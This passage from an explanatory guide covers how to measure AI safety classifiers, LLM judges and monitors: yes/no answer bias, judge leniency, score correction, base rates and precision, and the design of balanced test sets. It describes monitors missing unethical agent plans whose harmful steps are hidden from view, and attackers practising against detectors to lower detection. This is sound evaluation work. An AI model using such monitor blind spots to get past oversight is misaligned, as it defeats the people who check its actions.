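If every correct answer is yes, as when a test asks "Is this harmful?" only about harmful texts, the first model beats the third by 32 points without knowing any more, and if every correct answer is no, it loses by the same margin. If the test includes both kinds of question, an evaluator can calculate Youden's J by adding the accuracies on the two kinds and subtracting one. The result is k, here 0.60, whatever the value of g. Real models may know more about one kind of question than the other, so J won't separate their knowledge from their guessing as completely.

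*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) computes a model's accuracy separately on questions whose correct answer is yes and on those whose correct answer is no, and uses the lower of the two as its score. A model that always answers yes therefore scores 0, instead of the 50% it would get from the average.

### Evidence on which way models lean

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* They reworded 176 opinion questions from American surveys. One question asked whether the country was more united or more divided than before the pandemic. The new version began "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now" and offered yes and no as the options. They collected 50 answers to each version from nine models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation. Models that tended to agree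 would say yes more often than they had chosen "more united". The models showed no consistent pattern, and their answers also shifted when the questions contained typos, which barely affect people's answers.

Braun suspected that the wording had added noise, because it isn't always clear what "yes" means in reply to "wouldn't you agree". His own test used 7,595 questions about legal texts, each with two possible labels. They came from nine tasks, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. He put each question to five models in five ways. For a contract clause, these were:

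- "What kind of clause is this?", with "valid" and "void" as the options;
- "Is this clause valid?";
- "Do you agree that this clause is valid?";
- "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?";
- "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

Braun concludes that the models lean towards "no" in English, even in the last version, where "no" means the clause is valid. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish. The table converts his counts for the roughly 3,400 English questions into percentages and adds the percentages a perfect model would have.

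| Model | Neutral question: chose the first option | "Is it…?": said no | "Do you agree…?": said no | "Do you disagree…?": said no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86 | 41 | 33 | 41 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80 | 62 | 58 | 22 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88 | 29 | 25 | 47 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52 | 63 | 62 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 63 | 58 | 43 |
| All answers correct | 49 | 51 | 51 | 49 |

These figures don't support a general lean towards "no". Compared with the correct answers, three of the five models said no too often to "Is it…?" and two said it too rarely. All five chose the first option less often once it became a yes-or-no question, but most had chosen it far too often in the neutral version, so part of the change was a correction.

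The claim about the "disagree" version seems to rest on the wrong comparison. In that version "no" means the first option, but Braun compares it with how often the models had chosen the *second* option in the neutral version. For Llama-3.1-8B, he reports a 190% rise, from 479 to 1,390. The model had chosen the first option 2,915 times in the neutral version, so the like-for-like change is a fall of 52%. The other four models also show a fall, and all five said no less often than they should have. A better summary of the English results is that the models chose the first option less often once a question asserted it, whether choosing it meant answering "yes" or "no".

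The lean also varied by task. Two tasks supply about three quarters of the English questions. One asked whether a clause capped a party's liability. Mistral, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o recognised only about a third of the caps but classified about 99% of the other clauses correctly. The other task asked whether a sentence defined a term, and none of the five models answered no too often. Braun acknowledges that all the texts are legal and that he tried only one prompt for each version, so other subjects or wordings might give different results.

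#### Tests from 2026

Newer studies find leans in both directions. *RBCorr* (2026) found a moderate lean towards "no" in every model it tested on yes-or-no datasets, and larger models usually had less bias. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) found a lean towards "no" in every combination of model and language it tested, averaging 11 percentage points. When the questions contained a negation, the lean reversed in 19 of 48 combinations. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no", including current reasoning models.

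*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports a much more detailed test, with 20 moral dilemmas, ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, and 1.35 million trials. Huang asked each model "Do you approve?" and, separately, "Do you oppose?" A consistent model gives opposite answers. A model that answers no to both has a lean, but the cause could be the word "no", its position in the list of options, or a tendency not to affirm what the question proposes. To separate these causes, Huang also swapped the order of the options and, in other trials, replaced yes and no with neutral labels such as A and B.

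On Huang's scale, −1 means always answering no and +1 means always answering yes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91 when "yes" was listed first, and Huang's other figures imply a score of −0.49 when "no" was listed first. The average of the two, −0.70, measures the model's bias towards the word "no". Half the difference, 0.21, measures its bias towards whichever option came second. When the model could reason before answering, its score with "yes" listed first rose from −0.91 to about −0.2.

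GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, scored −0.08, which is close enough to zero to be chance. With neutral labels, however, it favored affirming whatever the question proposed (+0.42), the closest result in these studies to human acquiescence. This preference seems to have little net effect when the options are yes and no, so it may matter more for judges that answer with other labels.

Every configuration had at least one measurable bias. Huang didn't adjust for the number of comparisons, so some of the small biases may be due to chance, but the large ones are not. The models' lean was strongest on dilemmas where they were nearly undecided. If safety questions work the same way, a lean will affect matched negatives more than easy ones, and a test with only easy negatives will underestimate it. But moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, so the study can't show how much a lean reduces accuracy.

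Whether the lean is towards yes or no depends on the model, the wording and the task, so evaluators can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment. They can ask each question in both directions, or let the model answer in its own words and have a second model record the decision. When Huang tried the second approach, judges from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored.

### Judges that accept too much

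Judges have leaned more consistently in one direction, towards accepting the answers they grade. In most studies of judges, "positive" means a correct or acceptable answer, the reverse of the usual convention in safety tests, so the true negative rate is the share of bad answers that the judge rejects.

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts spent about 200 hours labelling the feedback from five of the models, and labels for a sixth model's feedback came from an earlier study. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback was accepted by all 14 judges.

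Accuracy would hide this, because only 7.6% of the labelled feedback was invalid. The table compares a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25%, a judge that accepts everything, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rejected more invalid feedback than any other judge.

| Judge | Valid feedback accepted | Invalid feedback rejected | Accuracy on this mix | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 92.4% | 50.0% |
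| 96% and 25% | 96% | 25% | 90.6% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 81.5% | 68.7% |

Accuracy puts the three in exactly the wrong order if the aim is to tell valid feedback from invalid.

Jain and colleagues first tried combining the judges' votes. A simple majority rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. A "minority veto", which rejects an item if at least four of the 14 judges do, rejected 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. They then used the votes to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. The largest error was 17.6 percentage points with the worst single judge, 4.8 with the majority and 2.8 with the veto, after repairs to badly formatted judgments.

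The veto misses 69% of the invalid items, but its error is only 2.8 points because invalid feedback is rare, so the invalid items it accepts nearly offset the valid ones it rejects. With 92.4% of the feedback valid, the veto would accept 93.5%. If only half were valid, it would accept 82%, an error of 32 points. The veto therefore works for comparing good models on this task, but it would badly overrate a poor one.

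Some judge models are too strict rather than too lenient. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) tested older judge models on answers to trivia questions, where people almost always agree about what is correct. The weaker judges accepted many more wrong answers. The judges that agreed best with people tended to reject correct answers more often than they accepted wrong ones. Some judges that agreed with people on over 90% of answers still gave models scores that were more than 10 points off.

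#### Examples in the judge's prompt

Developers often put a few graded examples in a judge's prompt, and these can make the judge more lenient. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested this by having Llama-3.1-8B judge another model's answers to questions about videos. They changed only the four examples in the judge's prompt. One set had one acceptance and three rejections, two sets had two of each, and the last had three acceptances and one rejection. For comparison, people labelled 200 answers from each of two datasets. The table shows the results for one dataset, NExT-QA, where people accepted 56.5% of the answers. The last two columns are calculated from the study's error counts.

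| Acceptances among the four examples | Answers the judge accepted | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | 73% | 62% |
| 2 (first set) | 55.5% | 63% | 54% |
| 2 (second set) | 55.0% | 68% | 62% |
| 3 | 86.0% | 94% | 24% |

With three acceptances, the judge accepted more answers than people did, by 29.5 points on one dataset and 19.5 points on the other. With three rejections, it stayed within 1.5 points of people on both. If all the answers had been correct, the judge with three acceptances would have looked like the best of the four, at 94%. Its last two figures are also close to those of a typical judge in *Beyond Consensus*.

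Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans towards acceptance, so accepted examples add to the lean while rejected ones only cancel it. Their figures give this little support, because with balanced examples the judge accepted on average half a point less than people did across the two datasets. They could have tested the explanation directly by recording the probabilities the judge gave to yes and no, but they didn't.

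The one-sidedness is also uncertain because each skew was tested with only one set of examples, and the set with three acceptances covered a different mix of question types. In a separate test with a single example, an accepted example led to higher scores than a rejected one, by 5 and 7 points on the two datasets, which suggests that the labels affect the scores. All the results come from one small judge, and nobody has tested four rejections or four acceptances. Balancing the examples takes no extra effort, so developers may as well do it.

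### Judges of harmful replies

When a judge checks for harmfulness, a positive is again the bad case. A common mistake is to call a reply harmful when it contains no real help. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for finding such mistakes. For each harmful request, it has four harmful replies and eight harmless ones that are safe, irrelevant or useless. A judge does well if it scores the harmful replies above the rest. The best of nearly 20 existing methods scored 0.823 out of 1.

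The language-model judges overrated the harm of useless affirmations, in which a model agrees to help but provides nothing harmful, even when instructed to count such replies as harmless. Zhang and colleagues discarded a similarly flawed judge that counted nearly every reply other than a refusal as a successful attack. A test set with only harmful replies and refusals would not reveal this problem, because a judge that only detects refusals would get every case right.

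ROUGE and METEOR, two old methods that only measure how much a reply's wording overlaps with that of a reference answer, did better than the language-model judges. They had an advantage because they were given a harmful reference answer for every request. Anyone evaluating new requests would have to write these answers first. The researchers also improved the language-model judges by writing instructions that define a harmful reply as unsafe, relevant to the request and useful. They then trained a judge on 300 examples chosen with the help of the word-overlap methods, and it had the best score on the benchmark.

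### Correcting a judge's score

If an evaluator knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, simple algebra can remove their average effect on a score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that dates from 1978, when it served to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Let θ be the true share of correct answers, q1 the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and q0 the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. The judge accepts a share q1 of the correct answers and wrongly accepts a share 1 − q0 of the others, so on average

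observed score = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0) = θ × (q0 + q1 − 1) + (1 − q0).

Collot and colleagues used the same equation, with violations in place of correct answers, to argue for choosing judges by balanced accuracy. Solving it for θ gives

θ = (observed score + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1).

For a judge with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7, the observed score is 0.6 × θ + 0.3.

| True share correct | Average observed score |
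|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.90 |

The judge overrates models whose true score is below 0.75 and underrates those above it. A model that never answers correctly still scores 0.30, and an observed score of 0.60 corrects to (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.50.

#### Why the calibration set needs incorrect answers

The evaluator has to estimate q1 and q0 from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. The estimate of q0 is the fraction of incorrect answers in the set that the judge rejected, so q0 cannot be estimated if the set has no incorrect answers.

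Suppose an evaluator collects 200 correct answers and the judge accepts 180. That gives q1 = 0.9 but says nothing about q0. If the judge's score for a new model is 0.60, the true score could be any of these:

| If q0 is | The true score is |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 |

More correct answers would not narrow this range. Adding a few incorrect answers helps, but the estimate is still imprecise. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±9 points for a calibration set with 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, and about ±24 points for one with 190 correct and 10 incorrect, if the true score is 0.50 and the test set is very large. The number of incorrect answers in the calibration set matters less when the true score is close to 1, because the test set then has few incorrect answers for the judge to get wrong.

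A random sample may contain very few incorrect answers. At the 7.6% rate found in *Beyond Consensus*, 200 answers would include about 15 incorrect ones. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten correct and ten incorrect answers, then using the first estimates to decide how many more of each to label. Looking for incorrect answers among those the judge has rejected would make the estimate of q0 too high.

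The correction also magnifies noise when the judge is poor, because it divides by q0 + q1 − 1. For a judge with rates of 96% and 25%, the divisor is 0.21, so a one-point error in the observed score becomes an error of nearly five points in the corrected score. If q0 + q1 = 1, the judge accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often, and no correction is possible.

Jain and colleagues' second remedy applies the same equation to many judges at once. They fitted the 14 models' true scores and the 14 judges' error rates together, using the models with human labels to fix the scale. Without human labels, the largest error was 15.8 points, because the fit reproduced the judges' leniency. Labels for one model made the method about as good as the minority veto, and labels for five cut the error to 1.2 points.

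Both methods assume that a judge's error rates are the same on the calibration answers as on the new ones. The share of correct answers can differ between the two sets without biasing the correction, as long as the judge recognises each kind of answer equally well in both sets. The assumption can fail if the new answers are harder to judge, or if someone changes the examples in the judge's prompt. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiment, replacing the examples lowered q0 from 62% to 24% on the same answers, so an evaluator who edits the prompt needs to estimate both rates again.

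## Base rates and why a good test score can mean mostly false alarms

A detector's true and false positive rates don't show how often its alarms are right, because that also depends on how common positive cases are. A well-known example is breast cancer screening, which von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, describe with these figures: mammograms catch 80% of cancers and correctly clear 90% of women without cancer, and 1% of the women have cancer. Among 1,000 women:

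- 10 have cancer, and the test flags 8 of them;
- 990 do not have cancer, and the test flags 99 of them.

The test flags 107 women, and 8 of them have cancer, so its precision is about 7%.

The formula for precision given earlier, which is a form of Bayes' rule, leads to the same answer, with b as the base rate:

precision = b × TPR / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR).

It is often easier to work with odds:

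odds that a flag is right = b / (1 − b) × TPR / FPR.

For mammograms, that is 1/99 × 0.8/0.1, or 8 to 99. A positive result multiplies the odds of cancer by eight, but the initial odds are so low that cancer is still unlikely.

If researchers tried the same test on 500 women with cancer and 500 without, it would flag 400 of the women with cancer and 50 of those without. The error rates are the same as before, but the precision is now 89%, which would apply only where half of the women tested had cancer.

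### Precision at an assumed base rate of 8%

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) applies this correction to AI monitors. It tests whether a monitor can tell that a plan will end unethically before any step is openly unethical. In one example, a professor facing complaints about unfair marking writes a standard rubric, trains the teaching assistants and adds a final review of grades. In the last two steps, which the monitor doesn't see, the professor uses that review to raise the grades of chosen students. Only three of 15 models flagged this plan. The benchmark pairs each unethical plan with an ethical one for the same task, so its classes are balanced and its negatives are matched to its positives.

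The paper then recomputes precision as if 8% of plans were unethical. The table shows the results for six models, with two columns calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Unethical plans missed | False positive rate (calculated) | Precision on a balanced set (calculated) | Precision at an 8% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 13.9% | 14.0% | 86% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 26.8% | 0.8% | 99% | 89.2% |
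| GPT-5.4 | 30.8% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 31.8% | 7.4% | 90% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 52.3% | 0.6% | 99% | 87.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 62.1% | 0.4% | 99% | 89.6% |

(The paper lists a seventh model, Qwen3-8B-Thinking, but its overall figures are identical to its figures for politics alone, which looks like a copying error.)

The share of flags that are wrong rises the most for Gemma. On a balanced set, one in seven of its flags would be wrong. Among 1,000 plans of which 80 were unethical, it would flag about 69 of the unethical plans and about 128 of the 920 ethical ones, so nearly two thirds of its flags would be wrong.

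*PreAct-Bench* calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of the unethical plans and has a precision of at least 70%. None of the models passes. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives the highest false positive rate that allows a precision of P:

FPR = b / (1 − b) × TPR × (1 − P) / P.

With b = 0.08, TPR = 0.75 and P = 0.7, this comes to 0.028. A monitor that misses a quarter of the unethical plans can therefore wrongly flag at most 2.8% of the ethical ones. This limit rises to 3.7% for a monitor that misses none.

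Four of the six models in the table are well inside that limit and fail because they miss too much. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct fails by less than two percentage points, and its false positive rate is under a third of what the standard allows. The monitors give each plan a suspicion score from 0 to 100, so a slightly lower threshold might be enough for this model to pass. GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct pass on academic plans taken alone, and the last two also pass on legal plans, though GPT-5-mini wrote the plans, which may make them easier for it to judge. The result is better evidence that these monitors miss a lot than that false alarms make them useless.

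GPT-5.4 had perfect precision because it flagged none of the ethical plans. The published rates imply that there were about 1,000 of these plans, so by the rule of three its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At a base rate of 8%, its precision would be at least 95%, but at a base rate of 0.1%, it could be anywhere from 19% to 100%.

### How rare the bad cases are

The 8% is the weakest number in this calculation. It is a rough estimate of the share of chatbot requests that are malicious, based on two collections of real conversations. *PreAct-Bench* states in a footnote that this is not the rate at which models misbehave, and uses it as the closest available proxy. There is no particular reason to expect AI agents to plan something unethical as often as users ask for something harmful.

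The conclusion depends heavily on the base rate. The next table shows, at each base rate, the highest false positive rate that meets the paper's standard with a 25% miss rate, and the precision Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct would have.

| Base rate | Highest false positive rate allowed | Precision of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2.8% | 89% |
| 1% | 0.32% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 0.032% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 0.0032% | 1% |

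Measured rates vary widely too. In the Taiwanese data behind TWGuard, 7.2% of cases were unsafe. Anthropic's classifier for weapons of mass destruction flagged only 0.05% of real traffic, so the harmful exchanges it caught were at most that share. Much of the difference comes from what counts as harmful, since many more people write something abusive than ask for help with nerve agents. Neither figure measures how AI agents behave.

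The matched negatives in *PreAct-Bench* may make the table understate precision in use. They are ethical plans for tasks where cheating is tempting, and most of what a deployed agent does is probably more routine.

### Two intrusions a day

Computer security researchers faced this problem decades ago. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical network with a few dozen users that produces a million log records a day. Two attackers a day try to break in, and each leaves traces in ten records. The base rate is therefore 20 in a million, or 0.002%.

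A detector that catches every intrusion and has a false positive rate of 0.001%, or one in 100,000, has a precision of only 67%. If it catches 70% of intrusions, which Axelsson considers more realistic, its precision is 58%. The large drop in detection has little effect because precision depends mostly on the false positive rate. Axelsson groups the records into 100,000 events a day, so a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 100 false alarms daily and at most two real ones, a precision of about 2%.

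Axelsson then compared this requirement with published tests of intrusion detectors. Several had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, while a few came close to the target. He concluded that the main limit on such a detector is its ability to suppress false alarms, and that evaluators should compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect rather than with the number of harmless events. Even a false positive rate of 0.1% can mean 50 false alarms for every real attack.

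The numbers of intrusions and records are assumptions, as Axelsson says. The claim that a security officer would stop paying attention if half of the alarms were false is also an assumption. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills, which suggested that many would lose faith in the alarm at an even lower share of false alarms.

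### Whether people ignore base rates

A misleading precision can do damage because people don't correct for rarity without being told to. The most famous evidence for this is from Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*. They gave 114 psychology graduate students a short description of "Tom W.", an orderly, unsociable student with a taste for science fiction, and asked them to rank nine subjects by how likely he was to be studying them. More than 95% ranked computer science above humanities and education, although another group had estimated that about three times as many graduate students were in humanities and education as in computer science. The rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with a third group's judgments of how similar Tom was to a typical student of each subject. The students also had little faith in the kind of personality test on which the description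 was supposedly based, which should have made them rely more on the base rates.

In a second experiment, 171 people read descriptions supposedly drawn at random from a set of 100 engineers and lawyers. Half were told that the set had 30 engineers, and half that it had 70. By Bayes' rule, if a description gives a 50% chance that the person is an engineer when the set has 30 engineers, it should give about 84% when the set has 70. The average answers were 50% and 55%. When there was no description, people correctly answered 30% and 70%. But a description written to be useless, which said only that Dick was married, able and well liked, brought the typical answer to 50% in both groups.

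Later work showed that the size of the effect depends on how researchers present the problem. In *Presentation and Content*, Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) repeated the engineer and lawyer experiment with 97 German students. Changing the number of engineers moved the average answer by 9.8 points when students were only told that the descriptions had been drawn at random, and by 17.3 points when each student drew the description from an urn. (Every sheet in an urn actually had the same description.) On a scale where 0 means ignoring the base rate and 1 means following Bayes' rule, the students scored 0.35 when they were only told about the draw and 0.63 when they did it themselves. In a problem about football results, which people are used to predicting and updating during a match, their answers were indistinguishable from those given by Bayes' rule.

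In *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, Koehler (1996) reviews such studies and argues that people almost always use base rates to some extent. They use them more when the rates are reliable, when they have learned them from experience, and when they can think of them as frequencies. Koehler also objects to treating every departure from Bayes' rule as a mistake, because real base rates are often ambiguous and unstable, and experimenters rarely check what people assume about the task. A published reply, *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), describes the critique as persuasive but possibly overstated, and defends laboratory experiments and the use of Bayes' rule as a standard.

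Koehler seems right that "people ignore base rates" is too strong, but that doesn't mean people can work out precision from a detector's error rates, which is a harder task. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis in which only 4% of people solved such problems when the information came as probabilities. With natural frequencies, which are counts like the 8 and 99 women above, 24% did. In their own study, many of those who failed had turned the counts back into probabilities. *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* reports higher scores, with 20% correct for percentages and 39% for counts. Professional experience doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* cites a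 study in which 79% of 160 gynaecologists got a breast cancer problem of this kind wrong.

So the counts are worth giving, but most readers will still get the answer wrong if they have to calculate precision themselves.

### People who use a skewed AI

Von Felten and colleagues tested what happens when people who may neglect base rates take advice from an AI trained on the wrong mix of cases. They recruited 46 people in the United Kingdom to judge whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, based on ten symptoms that don't clearly distinguish the three. The instructions said that colds were the most common human disease, influenza was common and dengue was very rare in Europe.

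Each participant judged 60 patients with each of two AI tools, answering once before seeing the tool's advice and once after. The researchers had trained one tool on equal numbers of the three diseases and the other on data in which about 90% of cases were dengue. The second tool was 95% accurate on its own training data but 73% accurate on a test set with a more even mix, where the balanced tool scored 82%. For the experiment, the researchers picked cases so that each tool was right exactly half the time. Any difference in how people used the tools would then come from the kind of mistakes rather than their number.

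Participants who started with a wrong answer switched to correct advice 55% of the time on average with the balanced tool, but only 12% of the time with the skewed tool. Participants were somewhat better at resisting wrong advice from the skewed tool, keeping a correct first answer 75% of the time, compared with 58% for the balanced tool. Many seem to have noticed that the skewed tool kept suggesting dengue and stopped listening to it, even when it was right. The researchers had planned these comparisons in advance.

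The results on base rates are weaker. Before any advice, participants chose dengue less often than a cold, so they weren't ignoring how rare it was, though they chose influenza about as often as a cold. Advice from the balanced tool cut the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by 21%, while advice from the skewed tool raised them by about 58%. Over the 60 patients, participants using the skewed tool became more likely to choose dengue even before seeing its advice on each one. Von Felten and colleagues interpret this as the tool's bias amplifying the participants' own.

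That interpretation is open to the kind of objection Koehler raised. The researchers changed their analysis after planning the study, so they treat these results as exploratory. More importantly, the diseases didn't occur at the stated base rates. Even among patients seen with the balanced tool, the three diseases were about equally common, and dengue was more common still among those seen with the skewed tool. A participant who concluded from the advice that these patients often had dengue was right. The experiment shows that people adopt the disease frequencies implied by a tool's advice, which matters if a safety monitor was trained on data full of attacks, but it doesn't clearly show that they were wrong to do so.

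### Whether language models use base rates

Evidence about language models is mixed and mostly concerns older models. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. *BASIL* (2025) summarises several studies in which models had trouble with Bayesian reasoning. In one of them, models departed from Bayes' rule more than people did.

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, report better results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They told the models that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and one as a nurse, and asked how likely each was to be the doctor. They then revealed that one of them had performed surgery and asked again. The models also estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery. Across 840 conversations, the models' second answers were close to what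 Bayes' rule gives from their own estimates.

However, this is a poor test of whether the models use base rates. In at least 99% of trials, they estimated that no nurses perform surgery. If so, whoever performed the surgery must be the doctor whatever the base rate, and a model that ignored the base rate would give the same answer. A better test would use evidence that fits both possibilities, such as a monitor's alarm.

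A monitor also has to be given the base rate before it can account for it. *PreAct-Bench* instructs the monitor to treat its suspicion score as roughly the probability that a plan contains something unethical, but doesn't tell it how common such plans are. Suppose that half of the plans in a test are unethical, and that plans with a score of 90 turn out to be unethical 90% of the time. If only 8% of plans were unethical, the same score would mean a probability of about 44%, and at a base rate of 1% it would mean about 8%. Even a model that reasons perfectly about each plan would give scores that are too high in real use if it assumed that unethical plans were as common there as in the test.

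### When many false alarms are acceptable

A low precision isn't always a reason to reject a detector. Checking a flag is worthwhile when

precision × harm prevented by a correct flag > cost of the check.

If missing an attack is 10,000 times as bad as having to check a flag, it makes sense to check flags even if only one in 1,000 is right. Similarly, doctors offer mammograms even though most positive results are false, because a follow-up test does much less harm than a missed cancer. The calculation is different if a flag automatically blocks the user, because every false alarm then does harm that no later check can undo.

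A second check can also raise precision. Suppose 100 of 100,000 exchanges are harmful, and a fast first monitor catches 95% of them with a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 95 harmful exchanges and 4,995 harmless ones, a precision of about 2%. If a slower monitor then checks the flagged exchanges, catching 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones, about 86 harmful and 50 harmless exchanges remain flagged. Precision rises to 63%, and people have to read only 136 exchanges instead of 5,090.

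This works only if the second monitor makes different mistakes from the first. If both react to the same alarming words, the second will often flag the same harmless exchanges. If it flagged 20% of the harmless exchanges that the first had flagged, 999 false alarms would remain and precision would be about 8%. The second monitor's false positive rate therefore has to be measured on harmless exchanges that the first one flagged, not on ordinary traffic.

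Human reviewers are harder to add because their attention depends on how often the alarms are correct. In Axelsson's example, one officer could easily investigate two or three alarms a day but might still learn to ignore them if most were false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is expensive when attackers are rare, but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies for deciding how to respond.

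### When the error rates change

Bayes' rule can correct for a different base rate, but only if the detector's true and false positive rates are the same in use as in the test. If the true positive rate halves, the odds that a flag is right also halve. A change in the false positive rate can lower precision far more, because that rate usually starts near zero and can rise by a much larger factor. A hundredfold rise, like Llama Guard 3's on harmless requests in jailbreak language, would cut precision from 90% to about 8% even if the base rate stayed the same.

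Attackers can lower the true positive rate by changing their methods, especially if they can buy or download the detector and practise against it. Axelsson describes a large evaluation for DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which detection fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors, but false alarms didn't rise to match. He suspected this was because the testers had changed the attacks between training and testing but not the harmless traffic, so the test could not have revealed a detector whose definition of normal behaviour was too narrow. He couldn't check this because export restrictions kept him from getting the data.

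The error rates also depend on when a monitor has to decide. In the main *PreAct-Bench* test, monitors see every step before the first openly unethical one. Gemma3-27B had an F1 of 0.89 on academic plans when it saw all of those steps, but 0.25 when it saw only the first 40%. On a balanced set, an F1 of 0.25 means it caught fewer than three in ten of the unethical plans. A developer who wants to stop an agent early can't use the error rates from the full set of steps, even with the right base rate.

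## How to build and report a balanced test set

Suppose a developer has trained a deception detector and wants to run it on a chatbot's replies and have people read the replies it flags. The steps below go from that plan to a published result. Their order matters because some early choices, such as what counts as an honest reply, are hard to change once the data exist.

### 1. State the claim

The developer needs matched negatives to show that the detector can tell lies from honest answers to similar questions. Showing that people who read its alarms will often find a lie requires ordinary negatives and a base rate.

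It helps to write the claim as one sentence, along with a result that would refute it. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, for example, required its monitor to catch 80% of the positives, and the monitor fell short. If no possible result would count against the claim, it is too vague. If every lie in the set came from a prompt, the set can test the claim "catches lies that a prompt asks for" but not the broader "detects deception", even though the broader claim sounds more impressive.

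### 2. Define the negatives

The next step is to write a rule for which replies count as honest, covering role-play, sincere mistakes and statements that are misleading but literally true. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests that two experts working separately should reach the same verdict on any test case. If they often disagree on the first 20 or so replies, the rule needs more work.

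Doubtful cases can go in a separate group, as suggested earlier for role-play, though labelling a third group takes more work. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) prefer clearly harmless requests for refusal tests. They contrast XSTest's question about stabbing a balloon with an OR-Bench request for help writing an email that resembles a phishing attempt, supposedly so the user can learn the warning signs. A model that refuses the second request may be following its developer's policy, so counting the refusal as an error seems unfair.

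### 3. Make matched negatives

The closest match for a lie is an honest answer that the same model gave to the same prompt. If the model always lies when given that prompt, someone has to write the honest answers or have a model write them. Writing them by hand is slow, and models tend to produce negatives that are too easy to classify.

MEMBRANE (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a guard that consults a memory of past attacks, in which each entry describes what to block and which similar requests to allow. To test it, Choi and colleagues took 320 harmful requests from HarmBench and had a model write a harmless counterpart to each, similar in topic and style. Raters scored how harmful a sample of the counterparts looked on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 1.23. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that these counterparts read like ordinary requests, and they used XSTest and OR-Bench's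 hard subset for a tougher comparison.

Rating a few dozen negatives this way shows early whether they are too easy. The developer should also make at least two kinds of negatives, such as honest answers to the same prompts and sincere mistakes, because each kind may remove only one shortcut.

### 4. Add ordinary negatives

The best ordinary negatives are a random sample of replies from the product itself. If privacy rules prevent this or the product is too new to have traffic, the next best source is a public collection of conversations such as WildChat, though its users may ask for different things.

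Published safety tests are usually a poor substitute for natural conversations with language models. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues reviewed 144 open safety datasets in *SafetyPrompts* and found very few that consist of such conversations. About half of the datasets were written by hand, usually by the researchers who published them.

Cleaning up the sample by removing long conversations, code or sensitive subjects also removes likely false alarms. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes this problem for a system meant to reduce false alarms about leaked passwords and keys. Cases that rarely appear in benchmarks can become common causes of failure. Real inputs are often ambiguous or cut short, so an ordinary sample with no messy inputs is probably incomplete.

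### 5. Look for giveaways

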